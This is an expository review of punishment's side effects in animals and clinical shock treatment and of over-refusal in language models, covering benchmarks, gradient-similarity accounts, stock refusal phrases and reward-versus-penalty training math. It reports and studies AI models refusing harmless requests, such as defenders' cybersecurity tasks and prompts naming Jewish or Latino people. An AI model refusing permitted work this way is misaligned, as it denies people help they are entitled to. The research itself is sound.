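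Balsam and Bondy argued in 1983 that reward and punishment have symmetrical side effects, and that those of reward can be harmful. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, objected that symmetry would make the side effects of reward the opposite of those of punishment, because punishment weakens behavior and reward strengthens it. If punishment can cause unpleasant emotions, aggression and a broad suppression of behavior, reward should be able to cause pleasant emotions, affection and a broad increase in behavior.

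Epstein's objection is a good one, but it doesn't show that unwanted side effects are unique to punishment. Pigeons also attack when food stops coming, whether or not theorists call this symmetrical. If reward also increases behavior that no one rewarded, as in his last pair, the suppression of unpunished behavior becomes easier to explain without fear.

### What clinicians have reported

In 2002, Dorothea Lerman and Christina Vorndran reviewed research on punishment as a treatment for severe behavior problems. Clinicians had reported crying, aggression and attempts to escape, but also welcome changes, such as more play and more interest in other people. Few studies had measured either kind of side effect systematically, so nobody can work out a reliable rate from them.

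In a 1969 study, Lovaas and Simmons gave painful shocks to three children with severe disabilities when the children injured themselves. The self-injury stopped at once and returned when the shocks ended. It was suppressed only in the places and around the people that the children had come to associate with shock. The children also whined less and avoided adults less. Sidman correctly predicted that the suppression would be temporary, but he was wrong that the children would avoid the people around them, at least in this small group.

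The clinical use of shock has since become rare, and the argument over it has become bitter. The United States Food and Drug Administration found that shock reduced severe problem behavior but had side effects, limitations and ethical problems, and it banned the devices that deliver it in March 2020 (Zarcone et al., 2020). A federal appeals court overturned the ban in 2021. A task force of the Association for Behavior Analysis International then reviewed the evidence and did not support a complete ban, but the association itself opposed the treatment under any conditions.

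Blenkush, O'Neill and O'Neill (2023), in *Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, argue that the association put ideology ahead of science, and cite Fontes and Shahan to dispute Sidman. They describe a woman who underwent 5,354 restraints and 329 variations of behavioral treatment before shock ended her lifelong destructive behavior. All three work at the Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts. According to *Response to ABAI Task Force on the Use of Contingent Electric Skin Shock* (2023), the center is the only program that still treats shock as acceptable care. Almost all new evidence on the side effects of clinical shock would therefore have to come from the center, which has the most at stake in the findings.

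The reappraisal supports Blenkush and colleagues less than they suggest. The evidence that side effects are inevitable is weak, but that does not show that they are rare in people who receive painful shocks. The ethical objections to causing such pain would apply even if there were no side effects.

### When nobody measures

People who share Sidman's caution can fairly answer the reappraisal by pointing out that studies can miss side effects. A researcher who counts only self-injury will not find that a child has begun to avoid the therapist or to hit a younger brother at home. Some side effects also go unrecorded because clients who leave treatment to get away from punishment supply no further data. And the person who chose the treatment often decides whether a reaction is worth reporting.

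Small samples also make side effects easy to miss. If aggression occurred in 60% of patients, researchers who treated three and watched carefully would still have a 6% chance of seeing none (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If they saw none in ten patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 26% by the usual 95% standard. Many clinical studies of punishment have only a handful of participants, so even a careful report of no side effects is weak evidence that they are rare.

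This reply is a reason to be uncertain rather than to accept Sidman's conclusion. The missing measurements could have shown improvements as well as harm, and researchers may be more likely to report a striking reaction than an uneventful treatment. Fontes and Shahan also want more data, and they say the field still needs a theory of punishment that predicts when side effects will occur and when they will last.

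### Conditional findings, not a law

The evidence does not show that punishment always makes animals fearful, aggressive and evasive, so it does not imply that penalties will have similar effects on every learner. Rats fight after a shock if they are crowded together and cannot get away. Pigeons leave a punished situation if a better one is available, and the rats that learned which lever brought the shock pressed only that lever less. Many punished animals show no lasting side effects, so a penalized model that never refused a harmless request would not be evidence against the comparison.

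Shocked rats attacked a nearby animal, but no one has identified any pain in language model training, and the model has no nearby animal to attack. The rat experiments therefore give little reason to blame training penalties for the hostile replies that chatbots sometimes produce.

The escape experiments are more relevant. A model cannot leave its training, but it can refuse a risky prompt. If graders seldom penalize refusals, refusing resembles the pigeon's second key, and even a mild penalty for harmful answers might make the model refuse much more often.

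## Over-refusal in models and how refusal spreads to harmless requests

Kim and Kim's model over-refused although nobody had penalized it. In other experiments from 2026, also without penalties, small models trained to imitate refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to ordinary ones began to refuse harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

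Tests for over-refusal use harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo. The best-known early test, XSTest (2023), has 250 such prompts, all handwritten. It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. XSTest has since become so easy that it no longer separates the best models from one another. OR-Bench (2024) used a language model to write about 80,000 harmless prompts from a list of alarming words, and other models to check them. It also includes a separate set of 1,319 prompts that are difficult even for strong models.

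Researchers don't agree on what to count as a refusal. Some search the answers for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Others have a second model judge each answer. Kim and Kim told their judge to count partial refusals and overly cautious answers as failures too. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the prompts are the same.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) avoided this problem by putting 21 models through the same tests with the same judges. All were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none was among the leading models of 2026. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% for a small DeepSeek model to 40.7% for Airavata, a model built for Indian users.

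Over-refusal had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models gave harmful answers to toxic prompts. Airavata gave harmful answers 11.7% of the time despite its many refusals, while the small DeepSeek model did so 29.7% of the time. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both over-refusal (0.8%) and harmful answers (0.16%), so a model can be fairly safe without refusing many harmless requests. The two judges agreed closely about over-refusal but much less about which answers were harmful, so the lack of correlation is less certain than the range of over-refusal rates.

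### Current models and their filters

Leading models rarely refuse harmless requests in their developers' own tests. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive topics. The refused requests mostly touched on chemical weapons, cybersecurity or human trafficking. In the system card (safety report) for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic puts the model's over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. These tests are not comparable to OR-Bench, which contains only prompts designed to look harmful.

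A newer model can over-refuse more than its predecessor. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused legitimate ones more often.

Claude Fable 5 shows why it matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, explains that a flagged request is either refused or answered by the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a message telling the user about the switch.

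In the system card for the two models, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal by the model itself on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. At launch, however, Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately made the filters cautious and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. That figure apparently includes justified blocks as well as mistakes.

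The filters probably explain much of Fable 5's high refusal rate on harmless chemistry questions, since chemistry is one of the subjects they cover. Testing Mythos 5 without filters on the same questions would show whether they do. Anthropic reduced mistaken blocks in the later Fable 5.1 below Fable 5's level at launch, but kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5.

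### How one refusal affects other prompts

A model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so training it on one prompt also changes its answers to others. Suppose that developers train a model to refuse a harmful prompt x. Let g(x) be the gradient of the log probability of refusing x, which is the direction in which the weights must move to make that refusal more likely. A small training step moves the weights by ηg(x), where η is the step size. The log probability of refusing some other prompt x′ then changes by approximately

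η g(x′) · g(x)

The dot product is large when refusing the two prompts requires similar changes to the weights, and zero when those changes are orthogonal. When it is negative, learning to refuse x makes the model less likely to refuse x′.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, use a version of this calculation to explain over-refusal. They split the change in the model's predictions into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current prediction and the answer in the training example, so training on a refusal the model already gives reliably has little effect. The second converts changes in the model's raw outputs into changes in probability. The third is the similarity K(x′, x) between the training prompt x and another prompt x′, which measures how far the outputs for the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. With the other factors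 fixed, the change in the probability of refusing x′ is roughly proportional to K(x′, x). Lu and colleagues apply this only to the first word fragment of the answer, which largely determines whether the rest will be a refusal.

Suppose a toy model represents each request with three features: a constant that is always 1, whether the request contains the word "kill", and whether its intent is harmful. A request for help killing a neighbor is (1, 1, 1). A request for help killing a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, is (1, 1, 0). A request for help baking bread is (1, 0, 0). The model has one weight for each feature, all starting at zero. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and refuses if the total is above zero.

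In this model, the similarity of two requests is the dot product of their features. Training the model once to refuse the neighbor request adds (1, 1, 1) to the weights. This raises the total by 3 for the neighbor request, 2 for the Python request and 1 for the bread request. The model now refuses all three, although it was trained only on the neighbor request, where refusing was correct.

A lesson in answering a request does the reverse and subtracts that request's features from the weights. The table shows the totals after each of five consecutive lessons.

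| Lesson | Kill a neighbor | Kill a Python process | Bake bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the neighbor request | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer the bread request | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer the Python request | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Refuse the neighbor request again | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer the Python request again | 1 | −1 | −1 |

After the bread lesson, the model stops refusing the bread request but still refuses the Python request. A lesson in answering the Python request fixes that, but the model then also stops refusing to help kill the neighbor. After one more lesson of each kind, it responds correctly to all three requests. Its weights are now −1 for the constant, 0 for "kill" and 2 for harmful intent, so the word "kill" no longer affects whether it refuses.

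In real models, the similarity between requests depends on billions of weights already shaped by pretraining, not on three labeled features. The toy model still gives researchers predictions to test. Refusal should spread most to harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and training on ordinary helpful examples should do little to stop this. Training on helpful answers to the lookalike requests should work better, but it should also weaken some justified refusals.

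### Over-refusal from imitation alone

Lu and colleagues tested their account on three small base models, which had been pretrained but had not yet learned to refuse. They fine-tuned each one on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public collection, together with 1,000 toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. The models only imitated these examples. As they learned to refuse toxic prompts, they also refused more of the harmless prompts that resembled them, and by the end they refused between 21% and 34% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

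Refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that resemble them rose together during training. Hasan and Biswas found no correlation between the two, which is consistent with this result because they compared finished models from different developers. Developers can use different training examples and methods, and some evidently separate the two kinds of prompt better than others.

Lu and colleagues also tracked how likely the smallest model was to refuse a few individual prompts. The probability of refusing one ordinary request, to describe how a hurricane forms, reached about 10% in the early and middle parts of training, even though the model's answers remained good overall. The constant feature has the same effect in the toy model, where learning to refuse the neighbor request also makes the model slightly more likely to refuse the bread request.

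They then estimated the similarity K directly, using 25 toxic prompts, 25 harmless lookalikes and 25 ordinary prompts. Toxic prompts and lookalikes were highly similar at the start and remained so throughout fine-tuning. Imitating the examples had evidently not taught the model to treat the two kinds of prompt differently. The samples were small, and the researchers had to approximate K because computing it exactly would have taken too much memory.

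Better evidence comes from changing how similarly the model represents toxic and harmless prompts. Before the usual fine-tuning, Lu and colleagues added a stage called contrastive refinement, which used 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes. They adjusted the model's early and middle layers to push the internal representations of the two groups apart and pull those within each group together. This stage did not train the model to answer or refuse. The model then went through the same fine-tuning as before, on the same refusals.

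| Model | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused, without and with refinement | Harmful prompts handled safely, without and with refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28%, 17% | 72%, 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66%, 29% | 95%, 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41%, 15% | 93%, 91% |

The refined models refused far fewer harmless prompts, with little or no loss of safety. OR-Bench is the fairer test because the lookalikes used in the refinement came from XSTest. The extra stage slightly reduced the models' general knowledge, and Llama-3-8B's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 56% to 51%. The stage may also have changed more than the similarity between the two groups. Even so, over-refusal fell by more than a third in every model while the refusals in the training data stayed the same, as the similarity account predicts.

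These models over-refused without any penalties, and every refusal they imitated was a response to a toxic prompt.

### Refusal weakens as prompts become less similar

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, measured how far refusal spreads. They took harmful training prompts and removed only the harmful part, leaving what they call a refusal trigger. For example, a request for the steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to access one and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels, each less similar to the original. At the third level, the filing cabinet request became a question about how to obtain documents safely in an office.

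The main experiment used a version of Llama-3-8B that other developers had altered to refuse almost nothing. Before fine-tuning, it refused 2% to 4% of the prompts at every level. After fine-tuning on refusals and ordinary helpful examples, it refused 71% of the triggers, 71% of the first rewrites, 64% of the second and 45% of the third. When fine-tuned without the helpful examples, it refused at least 96% at every level, so similarity to the triggers hardly mattered.

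A second model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed a similar decline in refusals, from 67% for the triggers to 32% for the third rewrites. This result is harder to interpret because, before the new training, the model already refused 22% of the triggers but only 3% of the third rewrites.

How often the model refused harmless requests depended heavily on the choice of helpful examples. With about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, the altered Llama-3 model refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems and 99% of a set of database questions. It had refused almost none of either before. When Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca examples with just 248 helpful ones built from the triggers, the model refused 1% of the math problems and 5% of the database questions. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from nearly 100% to 59%, still well above the 17% measured before any safety training.

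Helpful examples also worked better the closer they were to the harmful prompts. The model refused 21% of a set of everyday questions after training on examples built from the original triggers, compared with 55% and 60% for examples built from the second and third rewrites. Consistent with the toy model, the closest examples also weakened some justified refusals. The model failed to refuse 8% of one set of harmful prompts after training on the trigger examples, compared with 1.4% after training on Alpaca.

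Refusing 96% of math problems is a much more severe failure than any Lu and colleagues describe, even though the two studies used a similar number of Alpaca examples. The studies started from different models and gave refusals different relative weight, so the amount of over-refusal in one such experiment is a poor guide to the amount in another. Xue and colleagues also identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss a polite deflection.

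They also trained the altered Llama-3 model by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with a rule that checked whether they were harmful. With Alpaca as the helpful data, the model refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. That was about as many as after imitation, but the model refused none of the math problems. The reinforcement learning also included a term that kept the model close to its original behavior, and that term alone may have protected the math answers, so the result doesn't show that training on scores is generally more selective than imitation.

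Refusal declined from the triggers to the third rewrites, much like the generalization gradient in Honig and Slivka's pigeons, which pecked least at the punished color and more at colors further from it. For both the pigeons and the models, experience with similar but harmless cases narrowed the spread. The pigeons got that experience by continuing to peck at the safe colors, but a model that only imitates examples depends on developers to supply it. The pigeons' gradient followed shocks, whereas the models' appeared after imitation alone, so a gradient is evidence that learning has spread by similarity, but not that punishment caused the learning.

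### Why helpful examples do not fully solve the problem

Developers can include harmless lookalikes in the training data with correct, helpful answers, yet some over-refusal usually remains. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, looked for the reason in the gradients. For a harmless prompt, they define a refusal preference margin,

m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer)

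The margin is positive when the model considers the refusal more likely than the helpful answer. A training step on harmful prompts changes it by approximately

η (g_refuse − g_help) · g_harm

Here g_harm is the average direction in which the harmful examples push the weights, and g_refuse and g_help are the directions that would make the model more likely to refuse the harmless prompt and to answer it, respectively. If g_harm is closer to g_refuse than to g_help, every training step on harmful prompts also pushes the model toward refusing the harmless prompt.

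Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they measured gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat. The gradients from different harmful prompts were also similar, so their effects added up along a few directions. The gradients from harmless lookalikes varied more, and their effects accumulated less. A developer who uses equal numbers of harmful prompts and lookalikes may therefore still push the model toward refusing both.

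The model's internal representations apparently contained enough information to distinguish harmful prompts from lookalikes. In two-dimensional plots of these representations, the two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 and overlapped more in later layers. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that the model still uses.

The method took the training gradient from each helpfully answered lookalike, a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, and removed any part that lay along the main directions of the harmful gradients. A contrastive step also pushed the two groups apart. The training set had 200 harmful prompts with refusals, 200 ordinary prompts and 100 lookalikes with helpful answers. Before this training, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26% of OR-Bench's hard prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples raised that to 66%,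 and the full method raised it to 77%. The larger Llama-2-13B-Chat went from 20% to 59% with ordinary fine-tuning and 73% with the full method.

Gemma-7B-it, a Google model, started at 62%. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 58%, though it improved the model's results on XSTest. The full method raised it to 70%. Correct helpful examples can therefore help a lot, but they don't always, and the gradients plausibly explain why.

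These experiments do not show how over-refusal begins. All three chat models already over-refused, and several kinds of earlier training could have caused it. Chen and colleagues also say their analysis gives one sufficient explanation and does not rule out others.

### The stock refusal phrase

Refusals tend to be worded alike. A developer's refusal examples may nearly all begin with the same apology, whereas most helpful answers begin differently from one another. In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found far less variety of wording in safety data than in ordinary instruction data. They report that fine-tuning on such repetitive refusals often makes models refuse harmless requests.

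Kim and Kim's model answered 39% of XSTest's harmless prompts when its training examples included the stock statement, and 71% when the statement was cut. One explanation is that training on apologies and "I cannot" teaches the model to refuse, while training on reasons without those words does not. To check this, Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason instead. The model then answered only 44%, although the new opening contains no refusal.

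A fixed opening therefore seems to cause most of the over-refusal, whatever its wording. Moving the refusal statement to the end of the answer raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 39% to 60%, and replacing the single statement with 15 differently worded ones raised it to 55%. The model also answered more harmless prompts when the reasons named the specific harmful act, such as counterfeiting money (80%), than when they referred only to "this kind of behavior" (66%).

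A stock opening statement may encourage a model to rely on single words. Kim and Kim removed words from prompts to see which ones most affected how the model began its answer. After training on reasons alone, words that carried the meaning of the request mattered most in 78 of 79 harmless XSTest prompts. After training with the stock statement, they mattered most in only 7, while a risky-sounding word mattered most in 48.

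The researchers also added the stock statement only to training examples that contained one particular word. Refusals of harmless prompts then increased mainly for prompts containing that word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%, but about as many as before of those containing "drug", "kill" or "steal". However, it answered fewer harmless prompts about money whichever word the researchers chose.

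The same effect appeared without any training. Kim and Kim began the base model's prompt with five example exchanges, two of them about harmful requests. The model answered 81% of XSTest's harmless prompts when those two contained only reasons, but 52% when they also contained the stock statement. A model can therefore over-refuse just by continuing a pattern in its prompt.

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or a fixed sentence unrelated to refusing, mixing in ordinary examples. The model learned both responses almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, and also gave them to new harmful prompts. When the examples were instead safe answers written for each prompt, it did not settle on a fixed output. Learning a stock refusal thus looks much like learning any constant string.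 The model only has to detect that a prompt belongs to the harmful group.

At the start of training, the fixed refusal pushed much harder on the model's output layer than the answers written for each prompt did. It produced a gradient of size 59, compared with 54 for the unrelated sentence and 7 for the written answers. The measurement used four prompts, but it fits the idea that a stock phrase causes a large and fairly uniform change in the model.

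Training on more natural refusals did not reduce over-refusal in Zhang and colleagues' Llama-3-8B. On XSTest's harmless prompts, the model refused 9.2% of the time after training on fixed refusals and 9.6% after training on natural ones. This is evidence against the idea that stock phrases cause over-refusal, and it conflicts with Kim and Kim's result, which came from a closely related model.

The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues trained their models less strongly to refuse. Harmful prompts made up a tenth of their examples, compared with a fifth of Kim and Kim's, and they used nearly nine times as many ordinary examples. Their models refused only 61% to 68% of AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, whereas Kim and Kim's complied with 2% of it. Zhang and colleagues' models had little over-refusal to begin with, so changing the wording could reduce it less. Kim and Kim's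 stricter judge may also have counted some cautious answers as refusals when Zhang and colleagues' judge would not have. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so we can say only that the stock phrase is an important cause of over-refusal under some training recipes and perhaps a minor one under others.

### Refusal across a topic

Cybersecurity is a good field for studying topic avoidance because attackers and defenders use the same words. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These figures include vague answers that avoided useful detail as well as outright refusals.

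The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of those that did not, a ratio of 2.72. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of requests as equivalent in meaning, but the students wrote them for different purposes, so differences in the tasks may explain some of the gap. Judging by the rates, only about one request in 20 contained such a word, so most of the 291 refusals must have been responses to requests without one.

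A request's overall meaning predicted refusal much better than these words did. Campbell and colleagues converted each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and trained a program to predict refusals from it. Given one refused and one answered request, the program rated the refused one as more likely to be refused 83% of the time. A program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorization did so 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Refused requests also clustered together. On average, the models had refused 33% of the ten requests closest in meaning to a refused request, compared with 12% of the ten closest to an answered one.

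Telling the models that a task was authorized did not help. They refused 21.8% of requests in which the student mentioned being on the defending team or in the competition, and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove these claims but kept the tasks the same, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the claims probably caused some of the refusals. People who try to trick models into harmful answers often claim to be security researchers, so the models may have learned to associate such claims with requests they should refuse.

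The models refused some kinds of cybersecurity requests but not others. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system, which means closing its weak points, and 34.3% of those about analyzing malicious software. They refused none about reading system logs, a task whose vocabulary overlaps little with that of attacks. Refusal that spreads by similarity can therefore look like avoidance of a whole topic when it affects many requests in one part of it. For example, a user who asks mostly about malicious software would reasonably conclude that the model avoids all of cybersecurity.

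Hasan and Biswas found something similar with social groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 12% of those that mentioned Latino people. An earlier Llama model refused to respond to someone who had written only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might be discriminatory. Hateful prompts often name the same groups, so a model that has learned to refuse them could easily start refusing anything that mentions those groups.

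Neither study can show how the models learned to refuse harmless requests. Refusal could have spread from examples they copied, from penalties for answers that graders marked down, or from both.

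## Whether a penalty acts differently from a smaller reward

A grader can score harmful answers −1 and all others 0, or score harmful answers 0 and all others 1. Most people would call the −1 a punishment and the 1 a reward, but the most widely used training methods produce the same model either way, so with these methods the penalty has no side effects of its own. The results match because these methods depend on how an answer's score compares with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The sign of a score matters when developers leave out that comparison or train on answers that the current model did not write.

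### Adding a constant to every score

Suppose a model gives each possible answer y to a prompt with probability π(y), and a grader gives that answer the score R(y). The model's average score is

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Training adjusts the weights θ so that J rises. The direction of steepest increase is

∂J/∂θ = Σ R(y) ∂π(y)/∂θ

This sum runs over every possible answer, and there are far too many to compute. But the derivative of log π(y) equals the derivative of π(y) divided by π(y), so the sum is the same as

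∂J/∂θ = Σ π(y) R(y) ∂ log π(y)/∂θ

The right-hand side is an average over the answers the model gives, so developers can estimate it by having the model write a few answers, scoring them and averaging R × ∂ log π/∂θ. This is the policy gradient described earlier.

Adding a constant c to every score adds c Σ ∂π(y)/∂θ to the average update, which is c times the derivative of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so its derivative is zero. The average update is therefore the same for any c, positive or negative.

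The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so developers subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the average score for that prompt. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that the baseline may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the word fragment the model chooses next. Developers usually subtract a baseline to make the training updates less noisy.

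The grader has to add the same constant to every answer, once per answer. Adding it for every word would favor long answers or short ones, depending on its sign. Taking a point off only the harmful answers changes what the model learns, with the same effect as giving a point to every other answer, including refusals.

### The same advantages from rewards and penalties

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular method that builds the comparison in. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how it did relative to the group. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, give the formula as

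A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the answer's score, μ is the group's mean score and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose the model writes four answers, one good and three bad.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

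The advantages are identical whether the grader gives the one good answer 1 and the three bad answers 0, or gives the good answer 0 and the bad answers −1. The weights therefore change in exactly the same way, and nobody could tell from the trained model which scores the grader used. A score of 0 makes an answer less likely under the first scheme and more likely under the second.

Getting a shock and going without food are different events for a rat, and behavior analysts have separate names for the procedures that use them. GRPO has no such distinction. A below-average score makes an answer less frequent, which is enough to meet Azrin and Holz's definition of punishment, even if the developer thinks of every score as a reward.

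Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of a penalty's size when there are only two possible scores. If the bad answers get −10 instead of −1, the advantages are still 1.73 and −0.58. The size matters only when the grader uses at least three scores, for example separate ones for harmful answers, refusals and safe help.

How common the bad answer is does make a difference. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, work this out for right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0. If a share p of the answers is right, each wrong answer has an advantage of

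−p / √(p(1 − p))

A wrong answer, scored 0, has an advantage of −2.65 when one answer in eight is wrong, but only −0.38 when seven in eight are. The same score therefore discourages a rare mistake much more strongly than a common one.

When all the answers in a group get the same score, even −1, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model's weights. Animals respond very differently to shocks they can't avoid. Hunt and Brady's rats, for example, almost stopped pressing for food.

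### Single updates without a baseline

The constant cancels on average, but each update uses only the answers the model happened to write. Without a baseline, the sign of the score determines which of those answers change the model.

Suppose a model responds to a risky prompt with harmful help 60% of the time, safe help 30% and a refusal 10%. Each option has one adjustable number, called a logit. The model turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The derivative of an option's log probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the option's probability. With respect to any other option's logit, the derivative is minus that other option's probability.

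Suppose the model gives harmful help, and the grader scores it −1. With a step size of one, the logit for harmful help falls by 0.4, while those for safe help and refusal rise by 0.3 and 0.1. The new probabilities are about 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12. Harmful help loses 16 percentage points, of which 14 go to safe help and only 2 to refusal.

The table compares this with rewarding every answer that isn't harmful.

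| Scoring | What the model does | Harmful help afterwards | Safe help afterwards | Refusal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for harm, 0 otherwise | Gives harmful help (60% of the time) | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| −1 for harm, 0 otherwise | Anything else (40%) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 for harm, 1 otherwise | Gives harmful help (60%) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0 for harm, 1 otherwise | Gives safe help (30%) | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
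| 0 for harm, 1 otherwise | Refuses (10%) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Under both kinds of scoring, the three logits change on average by −0.24, 0.18 and 0.06, as the derivation implies. With rewards, however, a single refusal makes safe help slightly less likely and triples the probability of refusing. With penalties, no single step raises that probability by more than 2 percentage points. In this example, rewarding harmlessness carries a greater risk of a sudden jump in refusals than punishing harm does.

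That depends on the starting probabilities. If the model had refused 30% of the time and given safe help 10% of the time, the same penalty would have raised refusal to 44% and safe help to only 12%. The penalty mostly raises the probability of whatever the model already does second most often. After fine-tuning on examples of refusals, this may well be refusing. Penalties could then increase over-refusal that the model first learned by imitating those examples.

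Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, found a similar contrast in bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs. Their learner had three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and at first it chose the worthless one almost 90% of the time. They compared a low and a high baseline that made the updates equally noisy. With the low baseline, payoffs mostly counted as rewards, and the learner settled quickly, in some runs on the option worth 0.7. With the high baseline, payoffs more often counted as penalties, and learning could be slower, but all 15 runs ended at the best option.

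In a simpler problem with two options worth 1 and 0, Chung and colleagues set the baseline at −1, so that even the option worth 0 counted as a reward. Depending on the step size, 5% to 22% of runs got stuck on that option. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites early evidence that preventing a model from committing too early to a poor option may be more important than reducing noise.

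The constant can also fail to cancel on average if the answers don't come from the current model. Developers often train on answers from a slightly older version because they generate answers and update the weights in parallel. The average of ∂ log π/∂θ is zero only over the current model's answers, so developers have to reweight the older ones to restore the cancellation.

Penalties are the greater danger when a model trains on stored answers. A model that learns to avoid an answer stops writing it and so stops being penalized for it, but a stored copy can keep producing penalties long afterward. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) warns that when some scores are negative, the basic policy-gradient method is reliable only if the training answers are close to what the model would write itself. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes one remedy,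 lowering the baseline so that good answers carry more weight.

### One math problem, scored two ways

In *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) directly tested how the sign of the score affects a language model's training. They trained small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, on a single math problem at a time. One problem was to find how many hours a school nurse needs to check 90 children for lice at two minutes each. In every round the model wrote one answer, and they updated the model using the raw score, without subtracting a baseline.

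When right answers scored 1 and wrong answers scored 0, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B went from solving the nurse problem about 10% of the time to almost every time within about 200 rounds. Its accuracy on a large set of other math problems rose from about 2% to about 40%. Because this gain from one problem was so large, some of it probably came from learning to present answers in the expected format.

Hu and colleagues then scored right answers 0 and wrong answers −1. Neither Llama nor Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from Alibaba, learned to solve its training problem. Both models' average scores stayed near −1, and their accuracy on other problems kept falling in almost every run. Hu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the usual finding in bandit research, where shifting all the payoffs makes almost no difference.

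The likely explanation is that a penalty for one wrong answer does little to help the model find the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 10% of the time and each of 90 wrong answers 1% of the time. With one logit per answer and a step size of one, rewarding the right answer once raises its probability from 10% to 22%. Penalizing a wrong answer once cuts that answer's probability by almost two-thirds but raises the right answer's only to 10.9%, because lowering an answer that starts at 1% frees little probability for the others.

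Wrong answers are nine times as common as right ones, so in this simple model the logit of the right answer rises equally fast on average under both kinds of scoring. But a real wrong answer also contains correct steps and ordinary language. A penalty makes those less likely too, and when the model writes only one answer per round, nothing in the same update offsets this. Hu and colleagues did not test whether this caused the damage to their models.

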